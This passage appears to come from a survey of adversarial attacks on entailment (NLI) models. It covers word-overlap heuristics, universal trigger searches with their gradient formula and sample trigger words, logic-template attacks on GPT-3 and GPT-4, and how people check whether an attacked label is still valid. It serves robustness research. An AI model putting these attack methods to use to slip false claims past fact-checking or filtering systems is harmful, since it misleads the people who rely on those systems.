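McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each assumption, five where the assumption leads to the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They used only plausible sentences, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They then tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. Because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in these pairs, they counted either answer as "not entailed".

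All four models were nearly perfect when the correct answer was entailment. When it wasn't, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT, which had scored 84% on ordinary MNLI, was better than the older models overall but scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did best on clauses beginning with "if", recognising 49% of the time that the clause might not be true.

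People found HANS harder than MNLI, but they didn't make the same kind of error as the models. Crowdworkers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed pairs. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. MNLI contains 2,158 examples that support the broadest overlap assumption and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't ("I don't care" and "I care"). A model could learn to label that pattern a contradiction and still apply the overlap assumption to everything else. BERT's design doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since earlier tests showed that it can tell subjects from objects.

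The retraining results support this explanation. Adding 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI's training set, made BERT very accurate on HANS and left its MNLI score at 84%. But retraining could also create a new shortcut. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on passive sentences whose hypotheses didn't follow, but not on those whose hypotheses did. BERT then scored 0% on the withheld type, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

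*Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (Kim, Malon and Kadav, 2018) turns an entailed hypothesis into the passive and swaps its subject and object. "A woman is using a large umbrella" becomes "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", which is a contradiction. The three models tested got between 1% and 5% of these right. After retraining, two of them got 98% or more. The third, which ignores word order by design, reached only 50%.

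The success is partly misleading, because many of the swapped sentences are absurd on their own. A classifier given only the hypothesis identified 96% of them after the same kind of training. For a fairer test, Kim and colleagues swapped people's names in claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which Wikipedia sentences serve as premises. For example, the claim that Lois Lane's name came from Lola Lane's becomes the claim that Lola Lane's name came from Lois Lane's, which sounds just as likely. Retraining raised the best model's accuracy from 0% to 75%, but the test had only 69 claims. These swaps made up less than 1% of the training data, so including more of them might have raised accuracy further.

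### One changed word, or a few empty ones

An attacker can also exploit word overlap by copying the premise and changing one word. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) takes premises from SNLI's training set and replaces a single word or short noun phrase in each to make the hypothesis. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", which contradicts the premise under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Unlike TextFooler's substitutions, most of these swaps are meant to change the relation between the sentences, and 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions.

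Every new word already appeared in SNLI's training data, and Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, higher than on SNLI itself. The models, which all predate BERT, found the pairs much harder:

| Model, trained on SNLI | SNLI test set | One-word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
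| KIM (ESIM with word relations from WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% |

ESIM's errors show which lexical facts it had learned. It got 96% of the colour swaps right but only 3% of the planets, which SNLI's photo captions rarely mention. Its accuracy was 40% on word pairs that had never appeared in a training contradiction and 91% on pairs with five to nine such examples. The model could therefore learn that two words exclude each other, but only from several examples of the pair. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym swaps right, which Glockner and colleagues also attribute to overlap, since a model that predicts entailment whenever two sentences look alike will get every synonym right.

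Adding words can also mislead a model. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues tested six models on examples based on the kinds of error that existing models made. They called these "stress tests", a term that *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, credits them with introducing. In one test, they added "and true is true" to the end of an MNLI hypothesis. The addition is always true, so the correct label stays the same. But it lowers the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, which makes the pair look less like entailment. It also makes the hypothesis four words longer, and long hypotheses in SNLI tend to be neutral.

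A tautology containing a negation, such as "and black is not white", would similarly add a cue for contradiction. An attacker can use such a phrase without querying the model, because the same few words fit almost any hypothesis. Kim and colleagues report that word overlap, negation and mismatched length significantly changed the models' results.

### Trigger words that work on any input

A universal trigger is a word or short sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen label when the attacker adds it to any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for triggers automatically. Their triggers reduced accuracy on SNLI's entailed pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. The search required white-box access to one model, but the triggers also worked on other models.

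The search looks for the trigger t that minimises an average loss over the whole dataset:

t* = argmin E[ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

Here x is an input, f(t; x) is the model's output when t is placed before x, and ỹ is the label the attacker wants. The loss L is small when the model gives ỹ a high probability. The attacker starts with a neutral word such as "the", whose vector in the model is e, and computes the loss's average gradient ∇L at e over a batch of inputs. For any candidate word with vector e′, (e′ − e)ᵀ∇L estimates how much the loss would change if that word replaced "the". The attacker picks the word with the lowest value and repeats the process. The attacker can rank the whole vocabulary with one gradient, whereas querying the model with each word would take thousands of trials.

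Verma and Agarwal ran this search on ESIM to find single trigger words. They then attacked ELECTRA by putting these words in front of SNLI hypotheses. The triggers included "nobody" and "no" for entailed pairs, "cats" and "cat" for neutral ones, and "joyously" and "celebrating" for contradictions. For comparison, they also inserted random words from SNLI's vocabulary. The table shows ELECTRA's accuracy in percent on a sample of 1,000 validation pairs.

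| Correct label | No added word | Random word | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2 | 71.2 | 25.8 |
| Neutral | 86.7 | 84.0 | 25.8 |
| Contradiction | 91.1 | 91.6 | 83.6 |

The triggers are words that strongly indicate a different label in the training data. On Poliak and colleagues' measure, "nobody" and "cats" each scored 0.96 for contradiction, and "joyously" scored 1.00 for neutral. When a trigger was added at the front, ELECTRA labelled 74% of the neutral pairs as contradictions. It labelled 41% of the entailed pairs as contradictions and another 33% as neutral.

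Adding even a random word lowered accuracy on entailed pairs by 19 percentage points, and most of the new errors were pairs wrongly labelled neutral. Part of the drop on entailment therefore doesn't depend on the trigger's meaning. An extra word that isn't in the premise makes the pair look less like entailment, as "and true is true" does. On neutral pairs, a random word made little difference, so nearly all of the 61-point drop there came from the choice of trigger word.

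Accuracy on contradictions fell by only 7.4 points, which Verma and Agarwal attribute to the cues already in those hypotheses. The five most frequent give-away words for contradiction occur 312 times, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. If a hypothesis already contains a cue such as "sleeping", one cheerful adverb may not outweigh it. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Gururangan and colleagues found that even the most telling words are fairly rare.

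Another likely reason is that adding a trigger word can't easily suggest entailment, because models associate entailment largely with the absence of new material. ELECTRA's errors fit this explanation, since it labelled 15.8% of the attacked contradictions neutral but only 0.6% entailed. An attacker who wants a system to accept a false claim needs it to mistake contradiction for entailment, and these triggers almost never caused that error.

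Verma and Agarwal then retrained ELECTRA for one pass over 6,000 training examples, half of them with triggers. Its accuracy on attacked pairs rose to 90.1% for entailment, 87.5% for neutral and 92.0% for contradiction. On clean pairs, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for entailment and 1.9 for neutral, and stayed level for contradiction. The retraining undid the damage from triggers produced by the same search, but they didn't run a new search against the retrained model, so it may have learned only to ignore a handful of words.

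The triggers are also easy to spot. One attacked hypothesis reads "cats a funny human kicking". *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives "zoning tapping fiennes" as an earlier example and notes that simple rules can detect such strings. It proposes triggers that read naturally, but tests them on sentiment analysis, not entailment.

### Edits that follow the rules of logic

Trigger words and loose synonym lists leave the attacker unsure whether the correct label has changed. Natural logic offers more control. It is a way of reasoning directly on sentences, by tracking how the replacement of one word makes the whole sentence more general or more specific. Suppose the premise is "A dog is running on the beach" and the hypothesis is "A dog is running". The effect of replacing "dog" with "animal" depends on which sentence the attacker edits:

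| Edited sentence | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A dog is running on the beach | A dog is running | Entailment |
| Hypothesis | A dog is running on the beach | An animal is running | Entailment |
| Premise | An animal is running on the beach | A dog is running | Neutral |

The edited hypothesis is weaker than the original, so the premise still supports it. The edited premise gives less information, so the animal might be a horse.

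Negation reverses the effect of replacing a word with a more general or more specific one. "No dogs are on the beach" entails "No dogs are running on the beach". Changing "dogs" to "animals" in that hypothesis makes it stronger, so the pair becomes neutral, while changing it to "puppies" makes it weaker, so the pair stays entailed. Logicians call a position "upward monotone" if a more general word there makes the sentence weaker, and "downward monotone" if it makes the sentence stronger.

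*NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) turned these relations into an automatic attack on hypotheses. A parser identifies the direction at each word. The attack then substitutes synonyms, broader terms or narrower terms from WordNet, or inserts or deletes modifiers. It keeps an entailed pair entailed by making the hypothesis equivalent or more general, and keeps a contradiction by making the hypothesis equivalent or more specific, since a premise that rules out a sleeping dog also rules out a sleeping puppy. The attack uses a small language model to discard the least fluent candidates, then tries the rest on the victim model, up to 500 per pair.

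NatLogAttack's edits are more careful than those of ordinary word substitution. Given the premise "Betty lives in Berlin" and the hypothesis "Betty lives in Germany", NatLogAttack changed "Germany" to "Federal Republic of Germany". TextFooler changed "lives" to "dies", so the premise no longer supported the hypothesis.

Zheng and Zhu counted an attack as successful only if a majority of at least three crowdworkers agreed with the intended label and the attack fooled the model. This is stricter than the usual attack success rate. The table gives their results, in percent, for label-preserving attacks on BERT. MED is a dataset of upward and downward monotone sentences.

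| Attack | SNLI | MNLI | SICK | MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatLogAttack | 35.7 | 39.7 | 43.6 | 56.9 |
| TextFooler | 34.5 | 37.3 | 30.7 | 47.3 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 31.6 | 37.4 | 32.2 | 39.9 |
| PWWS | 29.9 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 45.9 |

NatLogAttack leads by a large margin on MED and SICK but by only one to two points on SNLI and MNLI. On SNLI, it needed 43 queries on average, compared with 58 for TextFooler.

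The same rules can produce edits that change the correct label, and the attack then succeeds if the model keeps its old answer. For the premise "She's wearing a nice big hat", the attack changed an entailed hypothesis to mention a "nice straw hat", which made it neutral, but RoBERTa still predicted entailment. Against BERT on SNLI, entailment-to-neutral edits succeeded 57.5% of the time, with an average of three queries. Edits that turned entailment into contradiction succeeded 37.9% of the time, and those that turned contradiction into entailment succeeded 33.4% of the time. Both averaged a single query, so successful attacks usually worked with the first sentence tried.

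These failures also seem to come from learned shortcuts. In one contradiction-to-entailment example, the premise describes two men at work and the hypothesis is "It is not true that nobody is working". RoBERTa labelled the pair a contradiction, as a model would if it processed "not" and "nobody" separately instead of combining them.

Natural logic doesn't settle every label, so the crowdworkers' check was necessary. Zheng and Zhu's rules compare the new hypothesis with the old one but don't check it against the premise again. If the premise is "A dog is running" and the hypothesis is "An animal is running", making the hypothesis more specific is supposed to give a neutral pair, but replacing "An animal" with "A dog" leaves the pair entailed. Their rule for neutral pairs has a similar gap. If the premise has a boy sitting indoors, the hypothesis "A boy is waiting for a friend" is neutral,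 but adding "outdoors" to the hypothesis creates a contradiction.

### Inference rules as templates

Natural logic can't express an argument with several steps, such as "if A then B; not B; therefore not A". *LogicAttack* (Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues, 2023) builds attacks from such rules. It takes pairs that a model has correctly labelled as entailment, treats each as a true conditional p → h ("if the premise then the hypothesis"), and inserts p and h into templates from propositional logic.

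One of their SNLI pairs has the premise "The dog runs towards the ball" and the hypothesis "A dog runs". Modus tollens, the rule in the last paragraph, changes the premise to "If the dog runs towards the ball, then a dog runs. No dog runs." and the hypothesis to "The dog does not run towards the ball". The correct label is still entailment.

The next table lists all the templates and their percentage success rates on SNLI. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and ⊢ separates the new premise from the new hypothesis. The correct answer is entailment in every row except "negated hypothesis", where it is contradiction. RoBERTa is a classifier fine-tuned on SNLI, and the other models received written instructions without solved examples.

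| Rule | Template | RoBERTa | FLAN-T5 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus tollens | (p→h) ∧ ¬h ⊢ ¬p | 99.7 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 50.6 |
| Constructive dilemma | (p₁→h₁) ∧ (p₂→h₂) ∧ (p₁∨p₂) ⊢ h₁∨h₂ | 34.7 | 0.6 | 34.7 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| Destructive dilemma | (p₁→h₁) ∧ (p₂→h₂) ∧ (¬h₁∨¬h₂) ⊢ ¬p₁∨¬p₂ | 93.6 | 87.3 | 90.4 | 46.7 | 18.8 |
| Bidirectional dilemma | (p₁→h₁) ∧ (p₂→h₂) ∧ (p₁∨¬h₂) ⊢ h₁∨¬p₂ | 73.4 | 15.6 | 63.5 | 16.3 | 11.7 |
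| Transposition 1 | p→h ⊢ ¬h→¬p | 99.7 | 82.0 | 79.6 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| Transposition 2 | ¬h→¬p ⊢ p→h | 95.4 | 94.2 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 16.2 |
| Material implication 1 | p→h ⊢ ¬p∨h | 98.6 | 94.5 | 54.6 | 25.5 | 11.1 |
| Material implication 2 | ¬p∨h ⊢ p→h | 85.6 | 33.0 | 35.4 | 12.9 | 29.8 |
| Negated hypothesis | p ⊢ ¬h | 1.1 | 0.6 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

RoBERTa and a related model, BART, resisted the attacks somewhat better after fine-tuning on several datasets, including Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool models. On SNLI, the attacks' average success rate was 56% against that RoBERTa and 49% against BART, compared with 76% against the RoBERTa trained on SNLI alone.

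GPT-4 was the most robust, averaging 20% on SNLI but 41% on MNLI, while ChatGPT averaged 33% and 46% respectively. All these models are now several generations old. Three solved examples in the prompt made the GPT models considerably more robust, and six gave no clear further benefit.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the models rely on simple heuristics, and note that templates with more negations tend to fool them more often. The shortcuts described by McCoy and colleagues and Gururangan and colleagues could explain many of RoBERTa's results. If a model treats a negated hypothesis as a sign of contradiction, it will fail on modus tollens and transposition 1 and get the negated hypothesis right, as RoBERTa did. If it does the same when only the premise is negated, it will also fail on transposition 2 and material implication 2. The constructive dilemma, the only template without a negation,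 fooled RoBERTa least often among the templates whose correct answer is entailment. Nakamura and colleagues don't report which wrong label the models chose, which would be the obvious test of this explanation. The templates also produce long, stilted sentences unlike anything in SNLI, which may itself cause errors.

Nakamura and colleagues almost eliminated the problem by fine-tuning RoBERTa on attacked examples. They made 9,000 of these from 1,000 SNLI training pairs and added them to the model's training data. The attack's success rate fell from 56.1% to 0.7%, and clean accuracy stayed at 91.6%. But the test attacks used the same templates as the training examples. BERT failed on the passive sentences that McCoy and colleagues withheld, which is a reason to doubt that RoBERTa had learned logic in general.

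To build this attack, Nakamura and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with sample sentences and their negations, then had it negate the premises and hypotheses. One author checked 500 of GPT-3's negations of SNLI sentences and judged about 98% correct. The destructive dilemma template uses four negations, so if errors are independent, about 8% of its examples contain at least one wrong negation (1 − 0.98⁴). That is small compared with RoBERTa's 94% failure rate, but not with GPT-4's 19%. The check didn't cover MNLI, whose sentences are more varied, so faulty negations may account for some of GPT-4's higher failure rate on that dataset.

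## Does the attacked sentence still have the same correct answer?

Most of the success rates in the last two sections rest on the assumption that the edit did not change the correct label. If it did, the model's new answer may be correct but counted as a failure. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) also notes that an edit can change the output a model should give, and that few of the methods it reviewed included steps to prevent this.

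Entailment is more exposed to this problem than sentiment or topic classification. A hostile film review stays hostile if "child" becomes "girl". But take a made-up premise, "A woman is carrying a toddler through the snow", which entails the hypothesis "A woman is carrying a child":

| Replacement for "child" | Relation to "child" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| kid | synonym | Entailment |
| person | broader term | Entailment |
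| baby | near-synonym | Disputed, since a toddler may or may not count as a baby |
| girl | narrower term | Neutral |
| teenager | different age group | Contradiction |

The search makes this problem worse because it keeps whichever candidate lowers the probability of entailment most. Against a model that understands these words, that candidate comes from the bottom rows of the table. As models improve, the search therefore tends to select more edits that change the correct answer.

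When Jin and colleagues tested their TextFooler attack on SNLI, people's labels for the original and altered sentences agreed 85% of the time across 100 attacked examples. On film reviews, agreement was 92%. Some of the disagreement on SNLI would have occurred without any edit, since annotators often differ on ordinary pairs. Even if every disagreement meant that the edit had changed the correct label, TextFooler's success rate against BERT would fall only from 95.5% to about 81%. Later studies asked people harder questions and got much worse results.

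### Why the automatic checks let bad edits through

Attacks usually rely on some mix of three automatic checks: the similarity between the vectors of the original word and its replacement, a sentence encoder's similarity score for the original and altered texts, and a grammar checker. Chiang and Lee tested all three on AG-News, a dataset of news items sorted by topic, in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022).

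They measured how well a similarity threshold on word vectors separates true synonyms from each kind of bad replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Antonyms scored 0.98, as expected of counter-fitted vectors. Synonyms of the wrong sense scored only 0.63. Other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", scored 0.43, so their vectors were usually closer to the original word's than a true synonym's were. A stricter threshold therefore favours ungrammatical edits.

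If an attack uses only a sentence encoder to check that meaning is preserved, antonyms can pass the check. Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms and found that the encoder's similarity score fell no faster than it did with synonyms. Replacing up to ten words with random common words still left the score at roughly 0.80 or higher, and attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The two passages share nearly all their words, and the encoder's training mostly didn't teach it to tell such passages apart. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) exploits this by attacking the encoder with antonyms chosen to keep the similarity score high.

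Antonyms make up at most about one in 300 of BERT's suggestions. But the attack may choose them more often than that, because it searches for words that change the model's prediction, and antonyms are likely to do so.

The grammar checker did little better. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool, a free proofreading program, found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

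They also checked whether PWWS, which takes its candidates from WordNet, substitutes synonyms. Of 26,600 replacements, only 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the sentence, and 75% were synonyms of it in some other sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". The 20% may be too low, since a program chose the intended sense of each word and will sometimes have chosen wrongly. A replacement also doesn't have to be a synonym to preserve entailment. Replacing "child" with "person" keeps the hypothesis in the table entailed, though the two words aren't synonyms.

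*Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that automatic scores for similarity of meaning generally agreed with human ratings on sentiment data. This is compatible with Chiang and Lee's results if the scores track meaning on average but aren't enough to decide whether a particular swap is acceptable.

A newer approach replaces similarity with entailment itself. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reword users' questions to a language model, and count a rewording q′ of a question q as equivalent only if each entails the other:

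Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) ∧ Entail(q′ ⇒ q)

A language model judges whether the original and attacked sentences entail each other. Checking thousands of candidates this way would take too much computation, so some of the attacks use embedding similarity during the search and apply the stricter entailment test only to the finished result. The test would reject replacing "child" with "girl", because a child need not be a girl. It would suit NLI well, since two hypotheses that entail each other should have the same label against any premise. However, the test is circular because the judge is itself an entailment model and may share the weaknesses of the model under attack.

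### What people make of the edited text

Raters' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When asked whether two sentences are "similar", people tend to say yes if the sentences share most of their words. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) therefore asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They tested attacks on film and business reviews, using 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset, with ten raters for each. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both below the threshold of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set.

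They then tightened TextFooler's checks until raters did agree, on average, that the meaning survived. This took a minimum similarity of 0.90 between words and 0.98 between sentences, along with LanguageTool. The stricter version's ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets. They ran it on entailment as well, and removed one check at a time to see which mattered most. These are its success rates against BERT:

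| Checks applied | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original checks | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| All three strict checks | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Strict, without the grammar check | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Strict, without the sentence check | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Strict, without the word check | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The table doesn't establish that BERT was robust all along and that the attacks had mostly been changing the correct answer. Morris and colleagues collected no human ratings for SNLI or MNLI, so nobody knows how many of the discarded edits had kept their label. The new thresholds also exclude edits that change the meaning, even though such edits can leave the label unchanged. The success rate for label-preserving edits probably lies in the very wide range between the first two rows.

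Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that the thresholds reject many substitutions that people accept, but they are even more critical of the attacks themselves. They took 100 word swaps from each of four attacks on BERT, showed crowdworkers each swap within an 11-word window, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether they agreed that it preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, with an average of 3.47 and 24% of its swaps scoring above 5 ("somewhat agree"). Only 7% of BERT-ATTACK's swaps scored that high. The figure was 3% for BAE, a similar attack that requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, so a strict threshold on the sentence encoder does not guarantee that people will judge the meaning to be preserved.

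Their best-known figure is that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. This is an extrapolation. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid, and treat the swaps as independent. If p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and q is the share of acceptable swaps, the share of valid attacks is:

p(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

With q at 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two and 1.4% if it changes three. Hauser and colleagues studied news items and business reviews, where attacks change many words. TextFooler alters about nine words in an average news item, by Chiang and Lee's count, but only one or two in an SNLI hypothesis. The formula would therefore give a much higher share of valid attacks for SNLI if q were the same there. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is generous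 because it treats word swaps as independent, while people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. But the estimate could also be too low if good swaps cluster in texts whose words have many synonyms, since more attacks would then consist entirely of valid swaps than the formula predicts.

Attacked sentences do better when people are asked for the correct label than when they are asked about meaning. *AdvExpander* (2020), which proposes an attack that lengthens sentences, also tests TextFooler on the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same. Three workers labelled each example, and their accuracy on TextFooler's pairs fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". That is a large drop for a task with two labels, but 71.5% is still far higher than the 1% to 4% of attacks that Hauser and colleagues would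 call valid, because a swap can damage a sentence's meaning without changing the correct label.

### How AdvGLUE filtered its entailment examples

AdvGLUE is a set of attacked examples that people have checked, and many later studies of language models use it. Wang, Xu and colleagues built it from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021). Three of the tasks are forms of entailment: MNLI, the smaller RTE, and QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

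They pooled 14 methods. Five edit words: TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, TextBugger (which introduces typos), SememePSO (which takes substitutes from a dictionary of word meanings) and CompAttack (which minimises the same quantity as SemAttack). Others paraphrase whole sentences or add distractions such as "and true is true" or a random web link. The rest of the material came from people, including pairs from Adversarial NLI.

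Wang and colleagues put each automatic edit of a word or sentence structure through four filters. The edit had to fool all three models used to make the attacks (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models), and a word-level edit could change at most 15% of the words. Five trained crowdworkers then labelled the edited text. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original one. The next table shows the percentage of successful MNLI attacks that each filter removed. Its last column shows the percentage of attacks judged by the crowdworkers that were kept.

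| Attack | Didn't fool all models | Too many words changed | Workers disagreed | Label changed | Kept | Kept, of those judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 42.6 | 37.7 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 12.9 | 65 |
| SememePSO | 44.2 | 36.6 | 10.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 23 |
| TextFooler | 43.2 | 45.9 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 22 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 41.8 | 38.6 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 20 |
| CompAttack | 35.1 | 38.1 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 17 |

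On average, 5.6% of these attacks survived on MNLI, 9.5% on RTE and 5.4% on QNLI. Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of attacked examples change the meaning or mislead people, but their own breakdown doesn't support this, because most of the rejected examples were never shown to a person. Some of those examples may be valid, such as an edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa.

Among the examples that people did judge, the survival rate was 29% on MNLI, 42% on RTE and 30% on QNLI. These figures are more informative, but they don't describe the attacks' raw output either. Requiring an edit to fool three models probably selects for changed labels, since good models should all move to the new correct answer. The limit on changed words has the opposite effect. Some unedited pairs would fail too, since the qualified workers' majority vote before the main task matched the official label on only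 85% of ordinary MNLI pairs. But the edits did make the pairs more ambiguous. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, agreement between workers was 0.62 on ordinary MNLI pairs and 0.33 on attacked ones. After filtering, it was 0.67.

Typos passed the filters about three times as often as word substitutions, which affects what AdvGLUE measures. Of its 1,864 MNLI test pairs, 402 contain typos and only 69 come from TextFooler, a word-substitution attack. Another 773, or 41%, are distractions or human-written examples, which weren't filtered because Wang and colleagues considered their labels reliable. Fine-tuned classifiers still did badly on the finished set, so changed labels can't fully explain the attacks' success.

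### When a nonsense edit still counts

If a stray letter gets a false claim past a filter and readers still understand the claim, the filter has failed, however odd the text looks. Chiang and Lee conclude that badly altered sentences are unsuitable for testing models because they aren't reasonable inputs, but attackers don't have to use reasonable inputs. Morris and colleagues require a natural appearance only in some settings. They don't require it for a pirated PDF, for example, because the people who download it know that someone has altered it and don't care. AdvGLUE likewise kept misspelled and ungrammatical sentences if the workers still agreed on the original label.

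The appearance of an attacked text matters more if a person will read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed texts from nine attacks to 378 participants, who identified about 60% of the altered ones as the work of a computer. A moderator who read every claim would stop many of them. In an automated fact-checking system, nobody reads the hypothesis first, so people's ability to spot altered text offers no protection.

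This defence of nonsense edits works only if the reader's answer stays the same. It doesn't justify TextFooler's change from "lives" to "dies", and it can't justify the dialogue attack that accepts a word similarity of 0.3 unless someone checks the labels. Nonsense edits are also harder to defend for entailment than for sentiment. A garbled film review can still be obviously hostile, but a garbled hypothesis may have no clear meaning, in which case it doesn't follow from anything. If a model moves such a pair from entailment to neutral, it is hard to call that a mistake.

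Labelling a garbled claim as entailed can't be defended in the same way. BERT was wrong on any reading to label "The boys are in band garment" as entailed. Untargeted success rates count such errors together with harmless changes to neutral, so they don't show how often an attack causes these errors.

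## How much accuracy do large language models lose on attacked entailment tasks?

Most of the attack success rates reported so far are for fine-tuned classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa. There is less evidence on prompted large language models, and how much accuracy they lose depends heavily on which model the attack was designed to fool.

An attack that queries the tested model until its answer changes comes closest to measuring the worst case. A fixed adversarial set contains inputs that fooled some earlier model, so a language model that does well on it has only resisted an attack aimed at another model. People who write questions to fool a model can test kinds of reasoning that synonym swaps can't. Once collected, though, their questions also become a fixed set, and its difficulty depends partly on the weaknesses of the model they were written to fool.

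### Attacks searched against the model itself

Formento and colleagues searched for synonym swaps to use against language models, but did not test entailment. Nakamura and colleagues attacked entailment, but they applied the same logic templates to every model and did not search for wording that would cause errors in GPT-4 in particular. The most direct test would run a search like TextFooler's on SNLI or MNLI against a current frontier model, and no such result has turned up.

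In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) tested models under attack, but neither of the datasets they name covers entailment. SST-2 is about the sentiment of film reviews, and SQuAD v2 tests question answering. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, while attacks on RoBERTa and on Flan-T5, a small instruction-trained model, never succeeded. They conclude that the last two are remarkably resilient.

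Gidatkar and colleagues' BERT result is also weak evidence about robustness. BERT classified 48 of 100 film-review phrases correctly as positive or negative, about as many as guessing would. The 45 correct answers that TextFooler then flipped were therefore probably right by luck. Gidatkar and colleagues describe no fine-tuning and say they relied on pretrained models. Without fine-tuning, BERT's output layer has random weights, which would explain a score at chance level.

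The RoBERTa test used only 20 inputs. The model got seven right, so BERT-ATTACK attacked only those seven, and it failed each time. Even an attack with a true success rate of 35% would fail seven times in a row about one time in twenty. RoBERTa's clean accuracy is 35% in one of the paper's tables and 20% in another, and Flan-T5's is 35%. A model that gives nearly every input the same answer would also have low accuracy and appear immune to attack, because no edit can change an answer that doesn't depend on the input.

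Attackers made an average of 240 queries per attempted attack on RoBERTa. Gidatkar and colleagues also cite this figure to suggest that effective defences are resource-intensive, but it measures the attacker's effort, not the resources needed to run a defence.

### Questions that people wrote to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used crowdworkers instead of a search program to write the attacks. Each worker received a premise and a target label, and was asked to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model gave to each label, which amounts to soft-label access. Workers had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model made an error, the worker explained why it might have failed, two other people checked the label, and a third broke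 ties.

One premise defines a melee weapon as one used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the premise, but the model predicted entailment. The hypothesis shares many words with the premise, so the overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues identified could explain the error. The worker changed how the words combine instead of looking for a synonym that the model handled poorly.

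The resulting dataset, usually called ANLI, came from three rounds. After each one, Nie and colleagues added the new examples to the training data and gave the workers a stronger model to fool. In the second and third rounds, they used several RoBERTa models and picked one at random for each turn, so workers couldn't learn the quirks of a single model.

| Round | Model to fool | Its training data | Source of premises | Average attempts | Confirmed errors |
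|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 3.4 | 18.3% |
| 2 | Group of RoBERTa models | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | Wikipedia | 6.4 | 8.1% |
| 3 | Stronger group of RoBERTa models | The same plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and others | 6.4 | 8.6% |

The last column gives the share of examples that the model got wrong and whose label the checkers confirmed. Across all three rounds, the models disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of examples, but checkers confirmed only about half of these as errors (9.5% of all examples). People trying to fool a model therefore write many doubtful examples, as automatic attacks do. ANLI is more reliable than the raw output of those attacks because its test sets contain only confirmed errors.

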